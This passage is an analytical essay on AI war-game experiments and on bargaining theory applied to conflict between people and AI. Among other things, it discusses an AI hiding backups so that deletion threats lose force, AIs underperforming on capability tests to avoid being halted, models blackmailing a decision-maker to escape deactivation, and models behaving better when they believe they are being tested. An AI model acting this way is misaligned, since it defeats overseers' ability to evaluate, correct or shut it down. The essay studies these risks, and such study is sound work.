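League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the models, but they say they can't be sure because they ran each version only a few times. Their models also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so either the goals or the way of choosing moves could explain why their models escalated less.

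Part of Payne's own record supports them. Claude explained one strategic nuclear threat by citing its role as the aggressor and an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again". A player instructed to press its advantage, or to settle a dispute on its own terms, goes against its instructions if it concedes. Its refusal to give way may therefore be obedience, which also explained much of the voting in Rehm's fishery.

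But the game's structure can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved very differently in the same scenario. In Payne's alliance crisis, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack in a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same crisis for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, which rewards answers that human raters approve of, gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that a deadline could overcome. He can't confirm this without access to the training details.

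Panda and Reddie blame the text that models learn from. Classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and commitment, and much less about how to end a war or live with losing one. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. The doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible and would account for a general tendency to escalate, but not for why League and Dawson's players twice found a way out.

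League and Dawson propose an experiment that could separate two of these explanations. A single version of one model would play one scenario a few hundred times, with goals either chosen by the model or set by the game, and with moves either written freely or picked from a menu. If goals set by the game raised escalation with both kinds of move, the earlier studies would largely have been measuring the effects of their own rules. The repetitions are necessary because running the same crisis prompt again can change a model's decision, according to earlier work cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026).

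### When refusing to yield costs nothing

Even a model that never gives way under any rules might not be willing to sacrifice anything. Suppose that a leader holds on to a province as long as

*v* > *wc*

where *v* is how much the leader values the province, *c* is the number of deaths expected from holding on, in thousands, and *w* is how much each thousand deaths counts. A leader who values the province at 100 points and counts each thousand deaths as 10 will hold on until the expected toll reaches 10,000. A player who values it at one point but gives deaths no weight will never let it go. The second player looks more determined, although it cares a hundredth as much about the province.

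Experimenters therefore can't use a record of refusals to tell devotion from indifference to the deaths. They could learn more by giving players ways to save lives without yielding, such as delaying an attack to evacuate a city. A devoted player who cared about the deaths would accept some delay, while an indifferent one would have no reason to. Experimenters could also raise the expected death toll and see whether the player's choices changed.

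In Payne's transcripts, when GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear strike, it specified military targets and wrote that it was avoiding population centres. This suggests that civilian deaths affected its choice, or at least that it had learned how strategists write about limited war. Gemini threatened its opponent's cities and wrote that "we either win together or perish together". A devoted actor might say the same, but Gemini had nothing to lose by saying it.

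The game in which GPT-5.2 played itself shows another problem with treating a lack of concessions as resolve. One side slowly lost territory throughout the 40 turns without choosing a concession or doing enough to stop the losses. It counts in the tables as a player that didn't give way, but a government that behaved like this would be giving up its land without admitting it.

Escalation also differs from sacrifice because most of the harm falls on other people. A leader who orders a nuclear strike risks the lives of two populations. Yaryna Arieva risked her own life when she joined the territorial defence, without threatening anyone's city. A model's readiness to escalate in a war game may help predict how it would advise a president, but it is very little help in predicting who would stay in Kyiv.

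### Grudges, survival and forgetting

In October 2026, a month after League and Dawson called for more AI war games, Cohen (2026) argued in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that language models may never be able to play such games as professionals do. Cohen is writing about matrix games, in which players argue for what their actions should achieve instead of looking up results in a rule book. A human player may arrive already resenting the person running the game or liking some of the other players. A model has neither feeling, and Cohen thinks such feelings help make a game more like real conflicts, where personal relations also affect decisions.

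Cohen's deeper objection is that winning means something different for a model than for people. People approach a war game as a test of whether soldiers, governments or whole civilisations would survive, and they balance their own interests against a general need for stability, whereas a model optimises its output for its goal. Cohen also doubts that models will keep secrets or respect the rules, and points out that they draw on far more information than any human expert and don't forget things as people do.

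Designers can meet some of these objections. Payne gave his models a memory in which old events faded but major betrayals stayed vivid, because people tend to remember intense moments. A model with such a memory can treat an opponent differently 20 turns after a betrayal. Whether this is a grudge depends on what the model would give up to get even. People sometimes hurt themselves to punish someone who has wronged them, but a model that only adjusts its estimate of an opponent's honesty would not.

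The point about survival is harder to answer, but it also applies to human games. Nobody at the table was in danger, including the attachés who played NATO. But human players have experienced fear and loss elsewhere, and a foolish move might damage their careers and reputations. Payne considers whether models use nuclear weapons readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. His other explanation is that people's restraint may be more fragile than it looks, since every past crisis ended without nuclear war.

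Human players have biases too. League and Dawson say that war games push people towards action more than real life does. Cohen is right that a model lacks much of what a person brings, but a game with people is therefore also weak evidence of who would die for a cause. Even Arieva, who did join up, had misjudged what it would be like.

### Teaching a model a leader's history

Designers could try to give models the grudges and loyalties they lack. James and Brahimi (2025), in *How AI with 'nurtured consciousness' could transform warfare*, want to train models on an adversary's culture, history and traumas. They distinguish "taught consciousness", meaning facts and procedures, from "nurtured consciousness", meaning what people absorb from identity, memory and emotion. These are their own terms for two ways of reasoning, and neither requires a machine to feel anything.

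One of their examples is a Chinese commander who might be cautious in mountains because of China's 1979 war with Vietnam. They argue that a model trained on Chinese military memoirs and doctrine could learn this caution, while a model that only counted units would miss it. For groups such as ISIS, they suggest training on religious texts, manifestos and the testimonies of martyrs. Such a model might predict when a symbolic event will lead to a suicide bombing, or whether killing a group's leaders will split it into more extreme factions.

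James and Brahimi agree with Atran that planners need to know what an enemy considers sacred. But they report no test of a model trained this way, and James is a founding partner of an investment firm with stakes in military AI companies. Their example of the commander shows why a test is necessary. A model could use the same memoirs to give an equally convincing portrayal of a commander who had studied mountain warfare ever since and was unusually confident about it.

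The choice of texts would also introduce errors. Martyrs' testimonies come from people who carried out an attack or were about to, so a model trained on them would learn little about those who changed their minds. Propaganda could distort simulations of states that control the press. League and Dawson cite research by Waight and colleagues, who found that models give answers more favourable to a government when users write in the language of a country where the state controls the media. A simulated Chinese leader might therefore show as much resolve as Chinese newspapers attribute to the country's leaders.

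The language of a prompt may also affect a model's restraint. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) investigates whether the Japanese language's associations make models more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. If prompting in Japanese does change a model's advice, a planner would have to work out whether the model had captured something about Japanese leaders or only about Japanese texts.

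A fair test would be to train one model on everything a leader had written and read up to a certain date, then have it forecast the leader's later decisions. A second model would get only the facts about forces and interests. The cultural training would be worthwhile if the first model forecast better than the second, especially on decisions that surprised other analysts. James and Brahimi themselves say that such systems need validation against observed behaviour.

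### A very precise wrong answer

The best argument for AI players is speed. League and Dawson estimate that AI can play hundreds of games in hours, while people play dozens over months. Designers can also change one detail at a time and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with human players, who vary from day to day. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes this as a way to stress-test theories of deterrence, which rest on a handful of historical crises and a limited number of games.

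But repetition removes only random error. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of a biased model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Suppose that human leaders would back down in 40 per cent of crises of a certain kind, and that a model backs down in 5 per cent. After 1,000 games, researchers would put the rate between about 4 and 6 per cent, still about 35 points too low.

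Using several models helps researchers find a bias that only one of them has, but not one they all share. If Panda and Reddie's explanation is right, we should expect shared biases, because developers train their models on much of the same strategic writing. To find those, researchers need an outside standard. No two countries have ever fought each other with nuclear weapons, so there is no record of such a war to check against. League and Dawson suggest comparing models with human players, mathematically optimal strategies and historical cases.

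In historical scenarios, a model may also repeat the historical record instead of responding to the situation. This apparently happened in a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, where France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that correctly had Ukraine fight on in 2022 might also have been repeating the record. League and Dawson propose changing historical scenarios gradually to find the point at which a model stops following the record.

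### Jobs worth giving to a model

The strongest case is for using models as analysts, because people can check their work. A large game can produce hundreds of pages of notes. Panda and Reddie suggest having a model search them for patterns across teams and for moments when players' stated reasons didn't match their decisions. If the model reports that three teams refused a ceasefire because they distrusted the other side, a researcher can read those passages. The players are still people, so any evidence about loyalty or fear comes from them.

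Models can also prepare games by writing scenarios, looking for inconsistencies and drafting answers to questions that players are likely to ask. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* examines a related use, in which simulated groups help researchers decide which experiments to run with real groups. A bad prediction would waste some time or cause researchers to overlook a promising experiment, but the findings would still come from people.

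There is some support for using language models as umpires in teaching. A few seminars at the US Army War College, where staff had found earlier games too rigid, used them in the 2026 academic year to speed up rulings and write detailed responses to students' moves. War Room (2026), the college's online journal, reports universally positive results and says that students could concentrate on planning instead of learning artificial rules. These results don't show that the rulings were correct, because a ruling in class only has to be plausible enough to make students think. A general who wants to know whether a real garrison would surrender needs a correct one. In games meant to answer such questions, a human umpire should decide when soldiers break and record the reason, or the organisers should run the game with several different breaking points.

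War games with AI players are useful for learning how the models behave. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games between AI systems as studies of human conflict. League and Dawson agree that such games mostly reveal things about models, but they expect future leaders to decide with AI advice, so a game without the AI would leave out part of the decision. Payne's results are useful here because a government that consulted GPT-5.2 would want to know that the model's advice might change sharply as a deadline approached.

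The evidence doesn't support using a model in place of a particular enemy to find out how much that enemy will endure. Payne says that simulation is useful for strategy only if researchers calibrate it against human reasoning. They could start by having experienced officials and officers play his crises with the same instructions and 30 actions. If these players sometimes chose the eight concessions that the models ignored, researchers would have a first measure of how the models differ from people. If they never did, the menu or the scenarios would more likely explain why the models ignored the concessions.

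## How resolve affects bargaining between people and an AI

Whether a government should concede anything in a crisis depends on what it could get by fighting. War destroys things that both sides want, so if they could foresee how it would end, both would do better to agree to that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks what prevents such agreements. Part of his answer concerns resolve, which is how much loss a party will bear before it gives way.

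### The bargaining range

Suppose that countries A and B both want a territory, and whoever wins a war will take all of it. A would win with probability *p*. Fighting would cost A the equivalent of a share *a* of the territory, and B a share *b*. On average, war is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so both sides prefer any settlement that gives A a share between

*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*

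These settlements make up the bargaining range. If *p* is 0.6, *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.8. A settlement that gives A 0.65 leaves B with 0.35, while war would be worth only 0.2 to B.

But B may count its losses as nothing, so that *b* is zero. War is then worth 0.4 to B, so B won't let A have more than 0.6. If A still believes that *b* is 0.2, it might demand 0.75 and expect B to accept. B fights instead, and A gets a war worth 0.5 to it on average, when it could have had almost 0.6 in peace. The two sides agreed about who was stronger, so a better count of troops and weapons would not have prevented this war.

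If A had known about B's resolve, it would have demanded less, so every country in B's position has a reason to claim to be resolved. Fearon argues that A therefore learns nothing from a statement that a less resolved country could make just as easily. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect on German leaders. Actions that a less resolved country would hesitate to take, such as mobilising troops, are easier to believe, but they can themselves bring war closer.

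A may also risk war knowingly. Suppose it thinks *b* is equally likely to be 0.2 or zero. If A demands 0.6, B will give way in either case. If A demands 0.8, it gets 0.8 if B gives way and 0.5 if B fights, an average of 0.65. If A cares only about the average, it will demand 0.8 and accept a 50 per cent chance of war. The larger demand has the higher average as long as A thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B minds its losses (that *b* is 0.2).

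There may also be no bargaining range. If B will never give up a holy city that makes up 60 per cent of the territory's value to A, A can get at most 0.4 by agreement, which is less than the 0.5 it expects from war. Fearon doubts that the nature of a prize often rules out compromise, because governments can add money, bring in other issues, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without fighting. But moral absolutists reacted angrily to offers of money, and people who hold a city sacred would be unlikely to stake it on a lottery. Fearon thinks domestic politics usually blocks such compromises. That is compatible with the evidence on sacred values, since a government whose voters are absolutists may be unable to accept a deal that its ministers would like.

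### Misjudging people and misjudging an AI

An AI could make A's mistake about people. For example, an AI outside its developers' control might demand three-quarters of a country's electricity. It might use property values, insurance tables and simulated respondents to estimate what people would lose by resisting, and conclude that they will give way. If the simulation leaves out most of the people who would fight no matter what happened, as simulations tend to, the AI will overestimate how much it can demand. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) says that leaders in a crisis often have to understand their opponent's point of view and the non-material losses of war, and warns that language models could destabilise this kind of bargaining.

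People could make the same mistake about an AI by threatening to delete it and expecting it to give way, because most people threatened with death would. But how much an AI loses by being deleted depends on what it values, and having copies can reduce the loss even if it wants to survive. *After Survival*, from gentic.news, quotes a 2008 paper by Omohundro, which notes that a system that replicates itself can survive the death of one of its clones.

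Suppose that people are now A and the AI is B, with the same numbers as before. The AI's cost of war, *b*, is 0.2, of which 0.05 is damage to its equipment and 0.15 comes from the certainty that a war would wipe it out. The AI then hides three backups, and people have an even chance of finding each one. The chance that they find all three is one in eight, so the 0.15 falls to about 0.02 and *b* falls to about 0.07. The most people can get by agreement falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. If they don't know about the backups and demand 0.75, the AI will fight, even if the backups make it no more likely to win. The backups have this effect only if the AI cares whether its weights survive, and not just whether a particular copy keeps running.

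An AI that wants something very much can also behave as if it were fearless. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize. If an AI would lose 20 points in a war over a prize worth 100, its relative cost, *b*, is 0.2. If the prize is worth 1,000 points to it, *b* is 0.02, even though the AI minds the losses just as much. As in the war games, its refusals could easily be mistaken for indifference to loss.

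*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI that grows more capable. The AI's loss from conflict is the fraction of its potential output that people could destroy, which shrinks if its output grows faster than their power to disrupt it. An AI that does not care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if the share of resources this requires is smaller than the fraction of its output that depends on them plus the fraction they could destroy. If people need a share of 0.3 and the two fractions are 0.2 and 0.15, the total is 0.35 and such a deal is possible. If the AI then doubles its output while people can do no more damage than before, the second fraction falls to 0.075. With the first still at 0.2, the total is 0.275, and the deal is no longer possible.

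Mohseni's result also means that people could lose a great deal in a settlement that both sides prefer to war. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and for people that could be less than they had before AI existed.

### Why Goldstein expects bargaining to fail

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), uses Fearon's model to argue that war between AI and humanity is a serious risk. He considers AIs that have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humanity. He leaves out vastly stronger AIs because a party that can win with almost no losses has little reason to bargain. He thinks misjudgement and broken commitments are both especially likely in such a conflict.

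He worries most that the two sides will misjudge who would win. Bargaining fails if their estimates of A's chances differ by more than *a* + *b*. With costs of 0.1 and 0.2, the gap has to exceed 30 percentage points. If an AI has no fear of loss and *b* is zero, bargaining fails with a gap of just over 10 points. High resolve therefore makes peace more sensitive to ordinary errors about strength.

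Goldstein expects people and AIs to misjudge their chances of winning a war against each other. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory, biological weapons may not harm an AI, and there have been no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. These errors would matter only if the two sides' estimates differed, which he thinks is probable. AIs may analyse evidence differently from people, and either side may bluff. People who think an AI can only ever be a docile tool will also put their own chance of victory at 100 per cent.

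Fearon assumes that both sides are rational. In his account, rational parties with the same information reach the same estimate of a war's likely outcome, so their disagreements must come from information that one side keeps private. Blind overconfidence is a no less plausible explanation for war, but it doesn't fit his assumption. Private information could make bargaining fail even between very capable parties. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that bargaining fails because of the parties' incentives, so making AI more capable may not help.

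Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and AIs that analyse data more as people do. But Mohseni points out that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to underperform on tests, even if its goals match theirs. In Mohseni's model, when hiding ability is easy enough and capable AIs are not too common, all of them hide it, and the test doesn't show which AIs are capable. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt an AI only on its capability.

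### Promises that a stronger AI might break

Even with perfect information, the sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose that people and an AI divide resources worth 1 each year for two years. If people fight this year, they win with probability 0.6 and lose 0.1 in the fighting, and the winner keeps everything for both years. War is therefore worth 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 to them. By next year the AI will be so strong that their chance of winning is only 0.1. War will then be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to them, so the AI will be able to keep everything. Even if it gives them everything this year, they get only 1 in total, so they do better to attack now.

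If the AI's cost of fighting is 0.2, war this year is worth 0.6 to it. Giving people 60 per cent each year would be better for both sides, since over two years people would get 1.2 and the AI 0.8. But the AI cannot guarantee next year's payment. Goldstein expects shifts in power like this because AI abilities can improve quickly and sometimes in sudden jumps. Some bargains would also shift power. An AI that agreed to an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, as would people who agreed to let the AI improve itself. He suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities and restricting the use of AI to improve AI.

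A willingness to sacrifice could help in bargaining, because someone who would rather die than break their word can make promises that a purely calculating person can't. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, treats human honour as an accident of evolution that training is unlikely to reproduce. It accepts that weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep deals, but predicts that this will fail once AIs become far more intelligent. The essay argues more persuasively that even if an AI could bind its future self, people could not tell a sincere promise from a lie, or from an honest mistake about what the AI would later want. A buyer who can't tell working cars from broken ones has a similar problem, even when some sellers are honest.

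The AI has reason to distrust people too. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* says people would have to offer an AI more generous terms to make up for the risk that they won't keep their promises. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that existing law makes conflict more likely, and propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and hold property so that both sides gain from continued trade. As Mohseni points out, those gains disappear once an AI no longer needs anything from people, so their proposal would work least well for the most capable AIs.

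### Limits on a war

Goldstein also worries that people and AIs could not keep a war limited. In his illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore benefits from holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

Countries base that expectation on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, such as coastlines, the ban on poison gas, and the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Many of these limits depend on both sides having similar things to lose. One country spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

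Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry by publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster people would destroy in return. He also suggests giving AIs bodies, or a territory such as Antarctica. But threatening a computing cluster deters an AI only if it cares about losing the cluster. The threat wouldn't deter an AI that had backups elsewhere and didn't need the cluster for anything important. People would therefore have to know what the AI valued before writing the list, and that is a large part of what they don't know.

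He also proposes giving each AI a strong national identity, so that it sides with an existing country and not with other AIs. That might prevent a war between AI and humanity as a whole. But it could also make the AI something like a devoted actor, willing to make sacrifices for one country and hostile to the others, which could make wars between countries harder to settle.

### Threats and payments

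Deterrence means stopping an opponent by threatening a loss that outweighs what it would gain. Atran criticises American strategy for depending on deterrence. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, described the goal as making the costs of war "too high", but Atran argues that raising them is unlikely to dissuade devoted actors. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) questions whether deterrence would work on an AI outside human control. Deterrence requires an opponent that perceives threats, weighs possible losses and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. Once an AI can replicate itself and secure its own computing power and energy, sanctions, legal liability and even force may have little effect on it.

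*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, provides some direct evidence from language models. It tested three models, all now old, in a scenario where they faced deactivation and could blackmail a decision-maker. Researchers told the models how likely an audit was, and harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as that probability rose. Warning the models that the engineers would be laid off, or that other instances of the agent would be deactivated, made no consistent difference, even though the models generally acknowledged these consequences.

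This suggests that people can deter some models but may choose the wrong threat. A general who assumed that an AI would protect its copies as a soldier protects comrades would have expected the warning about other instances to work. The result doesn't show that the models feared punishment, because some of the apparent deterrence may have come from models behaving better when they thought they were being tested. When the researchers told Sonnet 4 that it was in a test, its harmful behaviour fell as much as it did when the chance of an audit was high, while Opus 4's hardly changed.

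People could pay an AI to cooperate instead of threatening it. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) argue that an AI with bad goals has "little to lose" by rebelling, because people would shut it down anyway if it pursued those goals openly. Paying it to cooperate gives it something to lose. But if it values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe.

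They propose training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. In their example, an AI's satisfaction with wealth of *w* dollars is

*u* = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

which never exceeds 1. A rebellion with a 50 per cent chance of success is therefore worth at most 0.5, however large the prize. If the AI thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay it as promised, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. Because instances may not care whether other instances are paid, Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying each one separately. The method fails against an AI that considers victory more likely than payment.

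In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to give four models this attitude by training them to act on a written description of a risk-averse character. When they changed the format of the problems, the best versions of two Qwen models chose the intended option in 90 and 95 per cent of cases. Models trained directly on example answers did so in 46 to 57 per cent. With Gemma models, the new method did no better than training on examples, and one Gemma model became too cautious. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. The choices were about imaginary money, so they are weak evidence of what an AI would do when it could really take control.

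Risk aversion is close to the opposite of devotion. An AI that wants resources to make paperclips might accept a wage, since it can spend the money on paperclips. An AI that treats its goal as a sacred value would refuse to give it up at any price. If an AI mainly wants to survive, people could promise to preserve it. *Do not delete your misaligned AGI*, a forum post, recommends keeping copies of badly aligned AIs that cooperate with safety research, so that escape isn't their only hope. Backups that people hold and promise to preserve can make war less likely by giving an AI a reason to cooperate. Hidden backups can make war more likely because the AI has less to fear losing.

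### One party with one set of preferences

The argument for a bargaining range depends on each side acting as a single party and calculating consistently. Fearon acknowledges that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer its losses. A president might count Kyiv's losses as small for reasons other than devotion. Humanity is even less unified than a country, and some people would probably side with an AI, sell it electricity or try to use it against their rivals. Mohseni finds that if several groups can supply what an AI needs, they undercut one another until none has any bargaining power.

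It may be equally unclear who represents the AI. Goldstein says his argument covers anything from one very capable agent to a union of different ones. But a thousand copies with separate notes might make different demands, and a deal with one might not bind the rest. The model also requires *b* to be fairly stable. In Rehm's fishery, a paragraph of instructions changed how readily agents accepted their own removal, so new instructions could quickly make an estimate of their resolve wrong.

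Nobody has observed a war between people and an AI, so the evidence comes from games and human wars. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models played a repeated game in which each side had reason to fear a first strike. Adding players raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points, and every game with a known end led to conflict. War often came early, and some models justified striking first as a precaution. This supports the idea that distrust can cause war between AI players, but no people played and the models had nothing real to lose.

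In human wars, it can be hard to tell resolve from distrust, even afterwards. Britain fought on in 1940 although Hitler offered it better terms than France. Atran attributes this largely to Britain's values, but acknowledges that the British may also have doubted that Hitler would keep a deal. The Soviet Union's refusal to yield in 1941 is easier to explain, because Germany offered only enslavement or annihilation. If an AI refused every human offer, people would similarly be unsure whether it was unwilling to trade its goal for anything or expected them to delete it as soon as it gave up its weapons.

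Someone who knew an AI's resolve still could not predict a particular war with confidence. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a single war to explaining why a coin came up heads. A government that had measured *b* correctly could avoid demands the AI was sure to reject, but an accident or a misread signal could still start a war over a demand both sides would have accepted.
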